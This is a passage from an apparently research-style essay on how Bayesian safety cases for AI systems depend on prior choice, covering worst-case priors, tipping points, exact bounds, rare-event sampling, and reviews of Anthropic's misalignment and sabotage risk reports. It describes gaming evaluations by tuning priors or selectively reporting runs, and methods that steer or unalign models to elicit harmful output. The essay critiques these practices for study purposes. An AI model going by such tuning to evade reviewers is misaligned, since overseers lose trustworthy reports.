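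$$(1-p)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)p}{1-p}\right)^{n-1}.$$

This equals the usual $(1-p)^n$ when λ = *p*. When λ = 1, it equals 1 − *p*, because the first trial determines the other 299, which therefore add no evidence.

The assessor supplies a complete prior for *p* but, for λ, only the probabilities that the trials are positively or negatively correlated. Salako and Zhao also require the prior confidence in the claim to lie within a range set by those two probabilities. They then derive the joint prior that gives the lowest posterior confidence.

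With a uniform prior on *p* and a 1% chance of positive correlation, their theorem gives a worst case of about 24% for the running example, down from 95.1%. A 0.1% chance gives about 74%. The worst prior puts all the probability of correlation on systems with complete correlation and failure rates between about 1.5% and 2.5%. Such a system has about a 98% chance of passing every trial, while most systems allowed by the uniform prior would have failed long before the 300th. A longer clean run lowers the worst case further, to about 3% after 3,000 clean trials with a 1% chance of correlation.

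Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. The numbers support this conclusion, but complete correlation is an extreme possibility. Someone who can rule it out should include that in the stated beliefs. If every attack starts in a fresh session, it is not obvious how one failure could guarantee that the next attack succeeds. An upper limit on λ would raise the worst case, but the developer would need evidence for the limit.

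### The worst prior depends on the claim

Salako and Muhammad study a different kind of claim, the probability that the software will handle the next *m* demands without failure. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into intervals and assigns each a probability. The least favourable prior again puts each interval's probability at a single point. Most of these points are endpoints, but one can lie inside an interval, at a value that depends on the test results and *m*.

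For example, suppose a developer is 50% confident that *p* is at most 0.001 and has 300 clean trials. For the claim that *p* is below 0.01, the worst prior puts the other half of its probability just above 0.01. For the claim that the next 300 trials will also be clean, the worst prior puts that half at about 0.0039. A system with a 1% failure rate would probably fail in the next 300 trials, but it would probably have failed in the first 300 too, so the clean run has already made that rate unlikely. A rate of 0.39% is low enough to produce a clean first run fairly often and high enough to make a failure in the next 300 trials likely. The probability of a second clean run is 61% under the prior that is worst for predicting it and 70% under the prior that is worst for the claim that *p* is below 0.01.

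Salako and Muhammad describe the conservatism of CBI as "relative, not absolute" because a prior that is cautious about one claim may be generous about another. With the other half at 0.0039, the developer would be certain that *p* is below 0.01.

Salako and Muhammad also compare CBI with the reactor test of Littlewood and Wright, in which 4,602 clean demands gave 99% confidence under a uniform prior. The same number gives a 99% probability that the next 46 demands will be clean. Salako and Muhammad keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three intervals, and ask how many clean demands are needed in the worst case. They find that it takes between 39,294 and 46,861, depending on where the second interval ends. That is eight to ten times as many, even though all three probabilities match the uniform prior, which gives some idea of how much the original 99% depended on that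 prior's shape.

The worst case moves back towards the ordinary Bayesian answer as the stated beliefs become more detailed. Salako and Muhammad show this convergence for their predictive claim, and it also occurs in the running example. In the table, the developer's beliefs always agree with Beta(1, 99), but the amount of that prior the developer is willing to state varies.

| Failure rates at which the developer states a belief | Worst-case confidence that *p* < 0.01 |
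|---|---|
| 0.1% | 61.1% |
| 0.1% and 1% | 84.1% |
| 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 2% | 92.6% |
| Every tenth of a percentage point | 97.6% |
| The whole of Beta(1, 99) | 98.2% |

The claim passes easily under the full prior but fails with only four stated beliefs. A developer who wants the extra confidence has to defend more statements about the failure rate, and the table shows roughly how much each one contributes.

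### Popov's criticism

CBI finds the worst prior for one overall failure rate. Popov (2025) argues in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* that the single rate is itself the problem. A car's risk per mile depends on the weather, the road and the traffic, but a black-box model treats every mile alike. He proposes a white-box model with a separate failure rate for each set of operating conditions, plus a distribution for how often each set occurs.

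In Popov's main example, which is invented, a fleet drives 500 miles without an accident under five sets of conditions. Before the test, the prior gives 41.2% confidence that the accident rate is below 0.002 per mile. After it, the black-box model gives 56.0% and the white-box model gives 36.1%, so under the white-box model an accident-free test lowers confidence. Popov calculates 53.6% for CBI, which is above the white-box figure, and concludes that CBI does not guarantee a conservative answer.

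That figure is too high for a worst case, because it comes from putting the favourable share of the prior at 0.001, when the belief concerns rates up to 0.002. Putting that share at 0.002, the least favourable point, gives the no-learning case, 41.2%. This is still above 36.1%, so the correction narrows the gap but Popov's point still holds.

The cause of the drop is more debatable. The clean miles lowered the estimated accident rate in each of the five conditions. But the fleet drove about 25% of its miles in the most dangerous conditions, which the prior had expected to be only 10% of driving. The model treats test miles as evidence about future driving, so it raises the expected share of dangerous miles to 23%. As a result, the estimated average accident rate rises from 0.229% to 0.245% per mile. If the expected mix had stayed the same, the average would have fallen to 0.195%.

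So the result depends on why the fleet drove where it did. If the cars were in normal use, the miles show that dangerous conditions are more common than expected, and the black-box model does not account for this. If testers deliberately sought out difficult roads, their choice is not evidence about where future customers will drive, and the white-box model leads to the wrong conclusion. The same applies to red-teamers who concentrate on the most promising attacks.

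Popov also objects that CBI lowers confidence too much after failures. With two accidents in the 500 miles, CBI gives 0.003% confidence that the rate is below 0.002, compared with 33.6% under the white-box model. The low figure comes from the floor on the failure rate, which he set at one accident per 100,000 miles.

The CBI literature contains a partial answer to Popov, although none of it was written as a reply to him. Zhao and colleagues restrict their method to testing that statistically matches expected use, and leave testing with extra miles in difficult conditions to future work. Salako and Muhammad say that whether a prior is conservative depends on the statistical model as well as the beliefs, the observations and the claim. On that reading, a CBI result is a worst case only within its model. Popov's example is then a failure of the model, much like the failure of the perfect-grader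 assumption in the earlier examples, and a worst-case search over priors for *p* can't fix either failure.

### Imprecise probability for language models

HIP-LLM, the hierarchical model that divides a language model's work into domains and subdomains, models the mix of uses and also allows a set of priors. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou developed it with colleagues including Popov and Xingyu Zhao, one of the researchers behind CBI. It uses imprecise probability, in which an assessor who can't justify a single distribution reports a set of them and carries the whole set through the calculation. The result is an envelope, a lower and an upper curve for the posterior, instead of a single curve.

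Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate the idea with a coin that lands heads 3 times in 10. The set of priors contains every Beta(*a*, *b*) with *a* and *b* between 1 and 3. The posterior mean chance of heads ranges from 29% to 43%, which is wider than the 31% to 38% they report.

The same set is much less informative in relative terms when there are no observed failures. After 300 clean trials, the highest posterior mean failure rate is three times the lowest, and posterior confidence ranges from 58.5% to 95.2%, as in the third row of the first table.

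In HIP-LLM, a beta distribution describes the average success rate in a domain, and a gamma distribution describes how closely its subdomains cluster around that average. The assessor gives an interval for each of the four parameters of these distributions. In the paper's example, an assessor who expects a success rate between 80% and 90%, with confidence worth 30 to 100 observations, might let the beta distribution's *a* run from 8 to 18 and its *b* from 2 to 4. These intervals also allow Beta(8, 4), which has a mean of 67%, so a set of priors can easily include some that the assessor didn't intend.

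The experiments cover four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, on two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. Success rates ranged from 42% to 91%, so every benchmark produced many failures. The mix of tasks strongly affected GPT-4o's average. It answered 91% of questions correctly on one reading benchmark and 55% on the other, so its average falls from about 87% to 59% as the weight on the harder benchmark rises from 10% to 90%. The same change lowers Claude Sonnet 4.5's average only from about 89% to 85%.

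The priors mattered much less. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues simulated 1,900 results from a system whose true success rate was 58.6%, and the median estimate varied by 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points across the set of priors. With the correct mix of tasks, the median ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%, while the widest 90% interval ran from 54.5% to 61.0%. Random variation in the data therefore caused most of the uncertainty.

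As with the benchmark checks described earlier, ranges this narrow would still be wide for rare failures, since 0.8 percentage points is most of the 1% limit in the running example. The envelopes may also understate the worst case, because the standard set-up tries 160 combinations of parameter values per domain, drawn from the intervals, and the least favourable prior may lie at a corner of those intervals that none of the combinations reaches.

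### Searching a set with one fit

Finding the worst prior in a set can take many refits. Odnoblyudova and colleagues avoid this with a measure based on the Fisher divergence, which compares how steeply two log densities rise or fall at each point. When only the prior changes, the likelihood contributes the same slope to both posteriors and cancels. What remains is

$$F = E\left[\left(\frac{d}{dp}\ln\pi_0(p) - \frac{d}{dp}\ln\pi(p)\right)^2\right],$$

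where π₀ is the original prior, π is an alternative, and *E* is the average over the original posterior. The analyst can estimate *F* for any alternative from the draws of one fit. The global measure is the largest *F* in the set minus the smallest, which is zero if the set includes the original prior.

For beta, normal and many other common priors, *F* is a quadratic function of suitably chosen parameters and curves upwards. The analyst therefore only has to check the corners of a box of parameter values to find the largest *F* in it. Odnoblyudova and colleagues applied this to a model of 62 years of June temperatures in Finland with 14 prior parameters. Because the priors were independent, checking 28 corner cases was enough, and the search took negligible time compared with the roughly 15 seconds needed to fit the model.

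In the running example, the analyst first has to choose a scale. On the *p* scale, adding any number of pseudo-failures to the uniform prior makes *F* infinite, because the slope of ln *p* is 1/*p* and the average of 1/*p*² under the posterior is infinite. An estimate of *F* from posterior draws would still be finite, but it would not converge as draws accumulated. Odnoblyudova and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the average of the squared slope to be finite.

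In log-odds, the same change gives a finite value, about 0.99(*a* − 1)². Among Beta(*a*, *b*) priors with *a* and *b* between 1 and 3, *F* is then highest at Beta(3, 1), which also gives the lowest posterior confidence. A single refit under that prior would give the worst-case confidence of 58.5%.

The measure is less helpful for comparing priors one by one. Beta(1.1, 1) has an *F* of 0.01 in log-odds, and the safety claim fails under it. Beta(1, 99) has an *F* of 0.21, about twenty times as large, and the claim passes with 98.2% confidence. Like the distance used in power-scaling, *F* does not depend on the direction of the change or on the limit in the claim.

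In the temperature model, the worst prior had an *F* of 118 but left the predictions almost unchanged. Odnoblyudova and colleagues accept that raw values are hard to interpret and recommend using them for comparisons. They also prove that the measure bounds how far the posterior moves, both in its mean and in total variation distance, but only if the log densities curve downwards strongly enough in the tails. The posterior after a clean run, written in log-odds, doesn't meet that condition, because its log density approaches a straight line at very low failure rates.

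The measure needs smooth densities as well as the shared range mentioned earlier. This excludes the least favourable priors of CBI, which put all their probability at a few points. The search therefore gives a worst case only among priors that meet both conditions. That is reasonable for checking whether a default prior was a poor choice, but it can't replace a bound over every prior consistent with a stated belief.

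### When the range is too wide to use

Sceptics of worst-case methods object that a set of priors broad enough to satisfy everyone gives a range too wide to use. Even an ordinary set can do this. If *a* and *b* in a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior can each take any value from 1 to 12, posterior confidence in the running example ranges from about 0.01% to 95.7%.

In the 2010s, the mathematicians Houman Owhadi, Clint Scovel and Tim Sullivan proved results that take this objection much further. They studied sets of priors that fix only a finite number of features, such as a few averages, for models of continuous data. If the measurements are precise enough, the posterior result can range over every value that was possible before the data arrived. They also showed that two models can be arbitrarily close by standard measures of distance and still lead to opposite conclusions. They called Bayesian inference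 "brittle" under these conditions.

Suppose an evaluator running a red-team test records the full text of 300 replies instead of a pass or fail for each. A sensible model gives any exact set of texts a probability of perhaps 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. An opponent can invent a hypothesis under which the assistant is unsafe but was certain to produce exactly these replies. Even if the prior probability of that hypothesis is only 1 in 10⁹⁰⁰, the posterior odds favour it by 10¹⁰⁰ to 1. Beliefs about a few averages can't rule out a prior that gives the hypothesis such a small probability.

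Pass-or-fail scoring limits the damage a worst-case prior can do. Under the uniform prior, the probability of 300 clean trials is 1/301, so those trials can raise the odds of a rival hypothesis against it by at most a factor of 301. The research on brittleness also found that Bayesian inference is robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite. A developer loses that protection by moving to a richer model of the replies without also stating more beliefs about it.

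Supporters of CBI reply that a set should contain the priors that agree with justified beliefs, and that a wide range then accurately reflects how little the assessor can justify. Salako and Muhammad discuss a case in which the assessor divides the failure rates into only two intervals and the software fails once. The worst-case probability of future success is then zero, however many demands the software handled correctly. They call it "misguided" to dismiss this result as too conservative, because the stated beliefs allow it. The assessor can get a worst-case probability above zero only with evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect, which takes at least three intervals to express.

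This reply also works against the red-team example. Nobody could have described the opponent's hypothesis before seeing the 300 replies, so a set of beliefs that a reviewer could hold would not include it. But the worst case is then only as good as the beliefs that define the set. In the running example, the claim passes if the developer's prior confidence that *p* is at most 0.001 is 56%, and fails if it is 50%. Few people could say which number better describes their own opinion, and no evidence about an AI system is precise enough to decide between them.

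Salako and Muhammad suggest letting the assessor give a range for each stated probability. A developer whose evidence supported anything from 50% to 90% would then have to use 50% and would need 26 more clean trials. CBI still makes the disagreement easier to examine, because a reviewer can ask for the evidence behind one number instead of arguing about the shape of a curve near zero.

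## How should a safety case test and report dependence on the prior?

Conservative Bayesian inference reduces a dispute over the prior to a few stated beliefs. A developer who has used an ordinary prior can do something similar by changing it in a stated direction until the safety conclusion reverses. The prior at which this first happens is the tipping-point prior. A reviewer can then accept or reject that one prior, instead of considering every prior anyone might propose.

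### From the claim to the tipping point

A safety case could test its dependence on the prior in six steps.

1. State the claim, the limit and the pass mark before testing starts.
2. Choose a prior and write down the evidence for it.
3. Calculate how quickly posterior confidence changes as the prior changes.
4. Refit under a few alternative priors, named in advance.
5. Find the tipping-point prior in each direction that a reviewer might care about.
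6. Argue whether someone with the same evidence could reasonably hold that prior.

In the running example, the uniform prior is not based on any particular evidence, while Beta(1, 99) could be based on 98 failure-free trials of an earlier version. The claim passes under both priors but fails under Beta(2, 2). The table gives the other results.

| | Uniform prior | Beta(1, 99) |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior confidence | 95.1% | 98.2% |
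| Change per added pseudo-failure (initial slope) | −9.4 points | −3.9 points |
| Pseudo-failures that make the claim fail, predicted from the slope | 0.015 | 0.81 |
| Pseudo-failures that make the claim fail, by refitting | 0.015 | 0.56 |
| Share of prior probability, moved to rates between 1% and 2%, that makes the claim fail | 0.03% | 35% |
| Clean trials needed to pass with one extra pseudo-failure | 471 | 373 |

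The sixth step cannot be completed under the uniform prior, because nobody can tell whether their opinion is equivalent to 1 pseudo-failure or 1.015. The developer should therefore report that the claim passes but that this result depends on the choice of prior.

Under Beta(1, 99), a reviewer who moved 35% of the probability to failure rates between 1% and 2% would end up with about half of the whole prior in that range, and could fairly be asked to justify that. The 0.56 of a pseudo-failure is more worrying, because if the grader missed one real failure in the 98 earlier trials, the prior should have been Beta(2, 98), and confidence drops to 90.9%. The developer can address this doubt by having people reread the 98 transcripts, which is much easier than defending the shape of the prior.

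The direction in which the search changes the prior matters as much as how far it goes. As with power-scaling, a search that only removed pseudo-successes from Beta(1, 99) would find no tipping point. For a run with no failures, the search should at least try adding pseudo-failures and adding probability just above the limit.

A developer could use the last row of the table to set a target before testing. Under the uniform prior, a claim that must still hold with one extra pseudo-failure needs 471 clean trials instead of 298. Running 173 more trials is a substantial burden, but adding a hundredth of a pseudo-failure to the prior would then not overturn the conclusion.

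### When avoiding refits saves work

A computer can refit the beta-binomial model quickly enough to find a tipping point by repeatedly halving an interval, and about 20 refits will locate it to within a millionth of a pseudo-failure. There is therefore no reason to rely on the slope here. For Beta(1, 99), the table shows that the straight-line prediction of 0.81 overstates the safety margin by almost half.

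Reweighting saves substantial computation when the model needs a long simulation, as it might if it includes uncertain graders and groups of related attacks. In *Efficient Prior Sensitivity and Tipping-point Analysis for Medical Research*, Ohigashi and Sugasawa (2025) measured the saving in two medical cases using sampling importance resampling, which reweights the existing draws and then picks a new sample from them with probabilities proportional to the weights.

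The first case uses simulated data modeled on a lymphoma trial, with 280 treated patients, 140 controls, and 100 further controls from outside the trial. The prior includes a scale, *s*, for how much the outside controls may differ from the trial's own. A smaller *s* assumes that they are more similar, so the analysis borrows more from them. The hazard ratio compares the death rates of treated and untreated patients, and the analysis shows a benefit when the ratio's 95% credible interval lies wholly below 1. Ohigashi and Sugasawa started at *s* = 1.00 and lowered it in steps of 0.01 until the interval met that condition.

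Refitting the model at all 91 values took 201.9 minutes and gave a tipping point of 0.25, while one fit plus resampling took 1.0 minute and gave 0.26. Like these analysts, a developer who borrows trials from an earlier AI model has to ask how similar the two sources must be for the conclusion to hold.

The second case is a meta-analysis model that allows for some studies being biased. It had earlier been applied to hypertension and severe COVID-19. Ohigashi and Sugasawa tried 54 beta distributions as the prior for the probability that a study is biased. Refitting the model under these priors took 295.6 minutes, while resampling took 8.6 minutes. The two methods gave similar estimates, with small differences in some interval limits.

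These savings depend on how well the old draws cover the new posterior. The effective number of draws fell from 80,000 to 20,000 at the smallest *s* in the lymphoma case, and from 240,000 to about 22,500 in the meta-analysis. Ohigashi and Sugasawa advise starting from a broad prior and refitting whenever the conclusion is close to a decision boundary. They warn that no effective number of draws guarantees an accurate answer. A tipping point is always on a decision boundary, so their advice amounts to using resampling to search for it and confirming the result with at least one full fit.

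Medical regulators already expect this kind of analysis. Ohigashi and Sugasawa cite US Food and Drug Administration guidance that recommends submitting prior sensitivity analyses for medical device trials. They also cite a 2024 international guideline that refers to tipping-point analysis when a trial in children borrows data from adults.

### Where a prior check fits in a frontier AI safety case

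A safety case has to combine the failure rate with many other claims. Barrett and colleagues do this for part of a hypothetical case about cyberattacks, using a method called Assurance 2.0. They examine the claim that a developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. Evidence directly supports the lowest-level claims in the argument, called leaf claims. The assessor gives each leaf claim *C* a probability given its evidence *E*, written *P*(*C* | *E*), and also rates the side assumptions that connect the evidence to the claim.

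The simplest way to combine these probabilities is to multiply them, which assumes they are independent. A more cautious method subtracts each probability from 1, adds up the results, and subtracts that total from 1. With seven made-up probabilities between 60% and 90%, the product is about 17% and the cautious method gives zero. To reach 95% overall by either method, all seven have to be about 99.3%.

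The 95.1% in the running example is a *P*(*C* | *E*), so the prior check should start there. If it were one of seven inputs and the other six were at 99.3%, it would bring the product down to about 91%. Raising it to 99.3% would take 489 clean trials under the uniform prior and 694 under Beta(2, 2). The more parts a safety case has, the higher the pass mark each part needs, and the longer the developer has to test before the choice of prior stops mattering.

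Barrett and colleagues also want to know how much the evidence contributed, since *P*(*C* | *E*) may be high only because the prior probability *P*(*C*) was high already. Two of the measures they describe are

$$\log\frac{P(C\mid E)}{P(C)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(C\mid E)-P(C).$$

Both measures depend directly on the prior. Under the uniform prior, the trials raise confidence from 1.0% to 95.1%, so the measures are 4.6 (with natural logarithms) and 0.94. Under Beta(1, 99), confidence rises from 63% to 98.2%, and the measures are 0.44 and 0.35. The same 300 trials therefore count as much stronger evidence under the uniform prior, which is the more pessimistic of the two. A threshold for weight of evidence is easier to meet under the uniform prior, but a threshold for confidence is easier to meet under Beta(1, 99), so a safety case should report *P*(*C*) next to *P*(*C* | *E*) for every prior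 it considers.

A reviewer's alternative prior also counts as what the method calls a defeater, a specific doubt about some part of the argument. The developer has to refute each defeater, change the system or the argument in response, or accept what remains as a residual doubt. For example, a reviewer might object that one of the 98 earlier trials was a missed failure, and the tipping-point calculation shows that this would be enough to defeat the claim.

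For leaf claims that need a forecast, Barrett and colleagues replaced a panel of human experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o mini, assigned to 40 professional roles. The instances gave probabilities, received a summary of the panel's answers, and revised their own for up to five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, this panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters.

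Barrett and colleagues put an interval around each of those forecasts using a beta distribution with ten pseudo-counts. The number of pseudo-counts largely determines the interval's width. A 73% forecast has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points if it is given the weight of ten observations, and about 4 if it is given the weight of 100. They ask for a sensitivity analysis of the weights in a formula for deciding which defeaters to investigate first, but not of the number of pseudo-counts, which would be a natural thing to vary.

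Many safety engineers doubt that such numbers are worth calculating. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom viewed quantitative confidence methods negatively and one positively. Even Assurance 2.0's designers recommend using the numbers more for comparisons than as absolute values. A prior check needs only a comparison, because it tests whether the conclusion changes when the prior does.

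### What published cases and risk reports do

No published AI safety case or risk report appears to include a prior sensitivity check. The closest examples are in research on evaluation methods, where a few papers refit their models under several priors.

The main reason is probably that developers rarely state a prior or a failure rate. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, conclude that the risk from misaligned autonomous actions is "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses similar terms for its claims about misalignment, from "very unlikely" to "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that safety cases don't aim to estimate how likely or severe a harm is, and that most public attempts to estimate risk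 measure only what models can do. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

A prior can still strongly influence an argument made in words. Anthropic claims, for example, that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely in the models covered. The support includes experience with earlier Anthropic models, which acts much like a prior, and an assessment of the current models, which acts like test results.

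Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in October for the evaluation organisation METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

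That last doubt is about the likelihood, but it determines how much the prior matters. Suppose "very unlikely" means below 5%, and experience with earlier models puts the probability of unnoticed misalignment at 10%. If a reassuring assessment is four times as probable for a well-aligned model as for a misaligned one, the probability of misalignment falls to 2.7%, and the "very unlikely" claim holds for any starting probability up to about 17%. If the ratio is only 1.2, because a misaligned model would probably have produced a similar assessment, the probability falls only to 8.5%, and the claim holds only for starting probabilities below about 6%. These numbers are invented, but a developer could publish its own version of the calculation without claiming that its inputs were precise.

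A second review shows that a model with a low risk estimate may still have crossed a warning threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Tuning the prior until the warnings stop

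A developer who knows that reviewers will run a sensitivity check can adjust the prior until it passes. Kallioinen and colleagues warned against this misuse, and they want any response to a sensitivity warning to draw on knowledge of the subject.

In the running example, a developer could easily tune the prior to make the claim pass. If one of the 300 trials fails, confidence under the uniform prior is about 80%, but switching to Beta(1, 173) makes the claim pass again. This prior's mean of 0.57% doesn't look outlandish, but compared with the uniform prior, it adds the equivalent of 172 trials without a failure, which nobody ran. A check on posterior confidence would still give a warning, because raising the prior to the power 0.5 lowers confidence to about 90%.

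The developer could remove that warning by making the prior even stronger. With Beta(1, 400), confidence in the claim is 99.3%. It falls to 96.0% when the prior's power is halved and to 97.1% when an extra pseudo-failure is added, but the claim still passes in both cases. Every check is now reassuring because the prior has overwhelmed the data.

No sensitivity measure can distinguish this prior from one that the developer justified honestly before testing, because the two differ in when they were chosen and what evidence supports them. A safety case should therefore record the prior, the alternatives and the search directions before the trials begin, and list every prior the developer tried. The lymphoma analysis is a good model for this, because its definition of a tipping point requires a decision criterion and a search direction specified in advance.

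A developer may have a good reason to change a prior after seeing the results, such as finding that its units were wrong, but it should then publish both analyses. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it similarly published its original review along with an updated one and an appendix on the differences. Having the reviewer choose some of the alternative priors also helps, since the developer can't tune against priors it hasn't seen.

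### Do exact binomial bounds avoid the problem?

Classical statistics offers a way to bound the failure rate without any prior. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, upper limit after *k* failures in *n* trials is the value of *p* at which a result of *k* or fewer failures would have probability α:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j}=\alpha.$$

With no failures, only the term $(1-p)^n$ is left, and the limit is $1-\alpha^{1/n}$. For a 95% limit, α is 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is close to 3/*n*, which is the rule of three. For 300 trials without a failure, the exact limit is 0.994%, so the claim passes.

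This result also depends on whether the bound is one-sided or two-sided. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, which splits α equally between errors in each direction and so uses α/2 for the upper limit even when there are no failures. At the same 95% level, the upper limit for the running example is 1.22%, so the claim fails. It would need 368 clean trials to pass. A safety case that reports an exact bound has to state which version it uses.

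The one-sided limit is also the 95th percentile of Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k*), the posterior from a Beta(1, 0) prior, which has one pseudo-failure and no pseudo-successes. This is why the classical calculation always needs exactly one more clean trial than the calculation with a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). Using the exact bound therefore still involves a choice of how many pseudo-failures to add, but the procedure sets the number at one for every developer.

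However, the 95% means that over many tests, the limit would fall below the true failure rate at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular assistant meets the claim. Suppose developers test 100 assistants, 90 of which fail 1% of the time while the other 10 never fail. In tests of 300 trials, the 10 that never fail all pass, and so do about four of the others. Nearly a third of the assistants that pass don't meet the claim, even though the bound is wrong no more than 5% of the time. To calculate that share, a regulator would need a prior for how common bad assistants are.

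A developer can also tune an exact bound by choosing which test run to report. If ten successive versions each have a 1% failure rate and each is tested 300 times, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show no failures. Quoting the bound for that run alone would be misleading.

Nazeri and colleagues (July 2026) use exact bounds for a narrower quantity, the probability that a model produces harmful output in response to one fixed prompt. They also propose a new kind of bound that has no error rate. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The possible responses therefore form a tree, and the probability of any response is the product of the token probabilities along its branch.

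If a search finds two distinct harmful responses with probabilities of 0.04% and 0.01%, the chance of harm is at least 0.05%, whatever the rest of the tree contains. Nazeri and colleagues make the search efficient by steering the model towards harmful text along a direction in its internal activations. The bound is valid even if the steering works badly, because they add up the responses' probabilities under the original model.

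These sound bounds are lower bounds on harm, so they can refute a safety claim but can't establish one. A bound near zero could mean that harmful responses are very rare or that the search missed them. The developer still needs an upper bound to support a safety claim, and Nazeri and colleagues get theirs from ordinary sampling. In their example, which uses 99% confidence intervals, sampling found no harmful responses at one randomness setting and four at a higher one.

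Bounds that use no prior still depend on other assumptions. The upper bound requires independent samples, and both kinds of bound require a correct classifier of harm, so a grader that misses failures undermines them as it would a posterior. The tree method also assumes that once a response becomes harmful, it stays harmful however it continues. A bound for one prompt does not apply to the mix of prompts in a red-team test or in real use.

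### Making failures common enough to count

The posterior depends so much on pseudo-failures because there are no real ones to outweigh them. Rare-event estimation can supply some without hundreds of thousands of ordinary trials. The evaluator samples from an altered distribution, *q*, in which failures are more common, and corrects for the change. If φ(*y*) is 1 when an output *y* is a failure and 0 otherwise, and π(*y*) is its probability in normal operation, the estimated failure rate is

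$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\varphi(y_i)\,\frac{\pi(y_i)}{q(y_i)}.$$

This is importance sampling again, applied to the system's outputs instead of posterior draws. Suppose failures occur once in a million outputs, and the altered distribution raises the probability of every failure by the same factor, so that half its outputs are failures. Then 200 samples estimate the failure rate with a standard error of about 7% of the rate, while ordinary sampling would need 200 million outputs. At that precision, adding a pseudo-failure would hardly affect the estimate.

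In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) get the altered distribution by changing the model's weights. They train a copy of the model to make the rare event more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. The training uses a smoother score that rises as an output gets closer to the event, so it needs no examples of the event and can start from a record with no failures.

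The tests covered more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose true probabilities could be established independently. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, in the setting that was easiest to verify, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. With GPT-2 Small and 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16, for events rarer than one in ten million.

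An estimate with an error that large would be useless for comparing two good models, but it may be precise enough for a safety claim. If the limit is one in 100,000 and the estimate is one in 100 million, the true rate would still be about 60 times below the limit even if the estimate were 16 times too low. Applying these results to a real assistant is harder, because the two models tested had only about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and each estimate was for a fixed input and an event specified in advance.

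Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, vary the inputs instead. They turned school mathematics problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, and found that failures were concentrated on certain values. On a juggling template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the problem contained the fraction 2/7. Their method learns which values cause failures, samples those more often and reweights the results. It needed up to 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling to reach the same precision. It also separated models that looked equally good. On one template, two models with more than 99.9% accuracy had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

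This method updates its sampling distribution only when a round of sampling produces failures. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to study. The method also requires a known probability for every input. A mathematics template provides these probabilities, but nobody has a list of all the attacks that misusers might try, with a probability for each.

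Both methods can also underestimate the failure rate without any sign of trouble in the weights. This happens when the altered distribution almost never produces some kind of failure that matters in normal operation, so a typical sample contains none of it. Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage and treat it as a central difficulty. A developer could test for it by planting a rare failure of known frequency in a copy of the assistant and checking whether the method recovers that frequency. The result would give a reviewer some evidence about how much probability to reserve for failures the search did not find.
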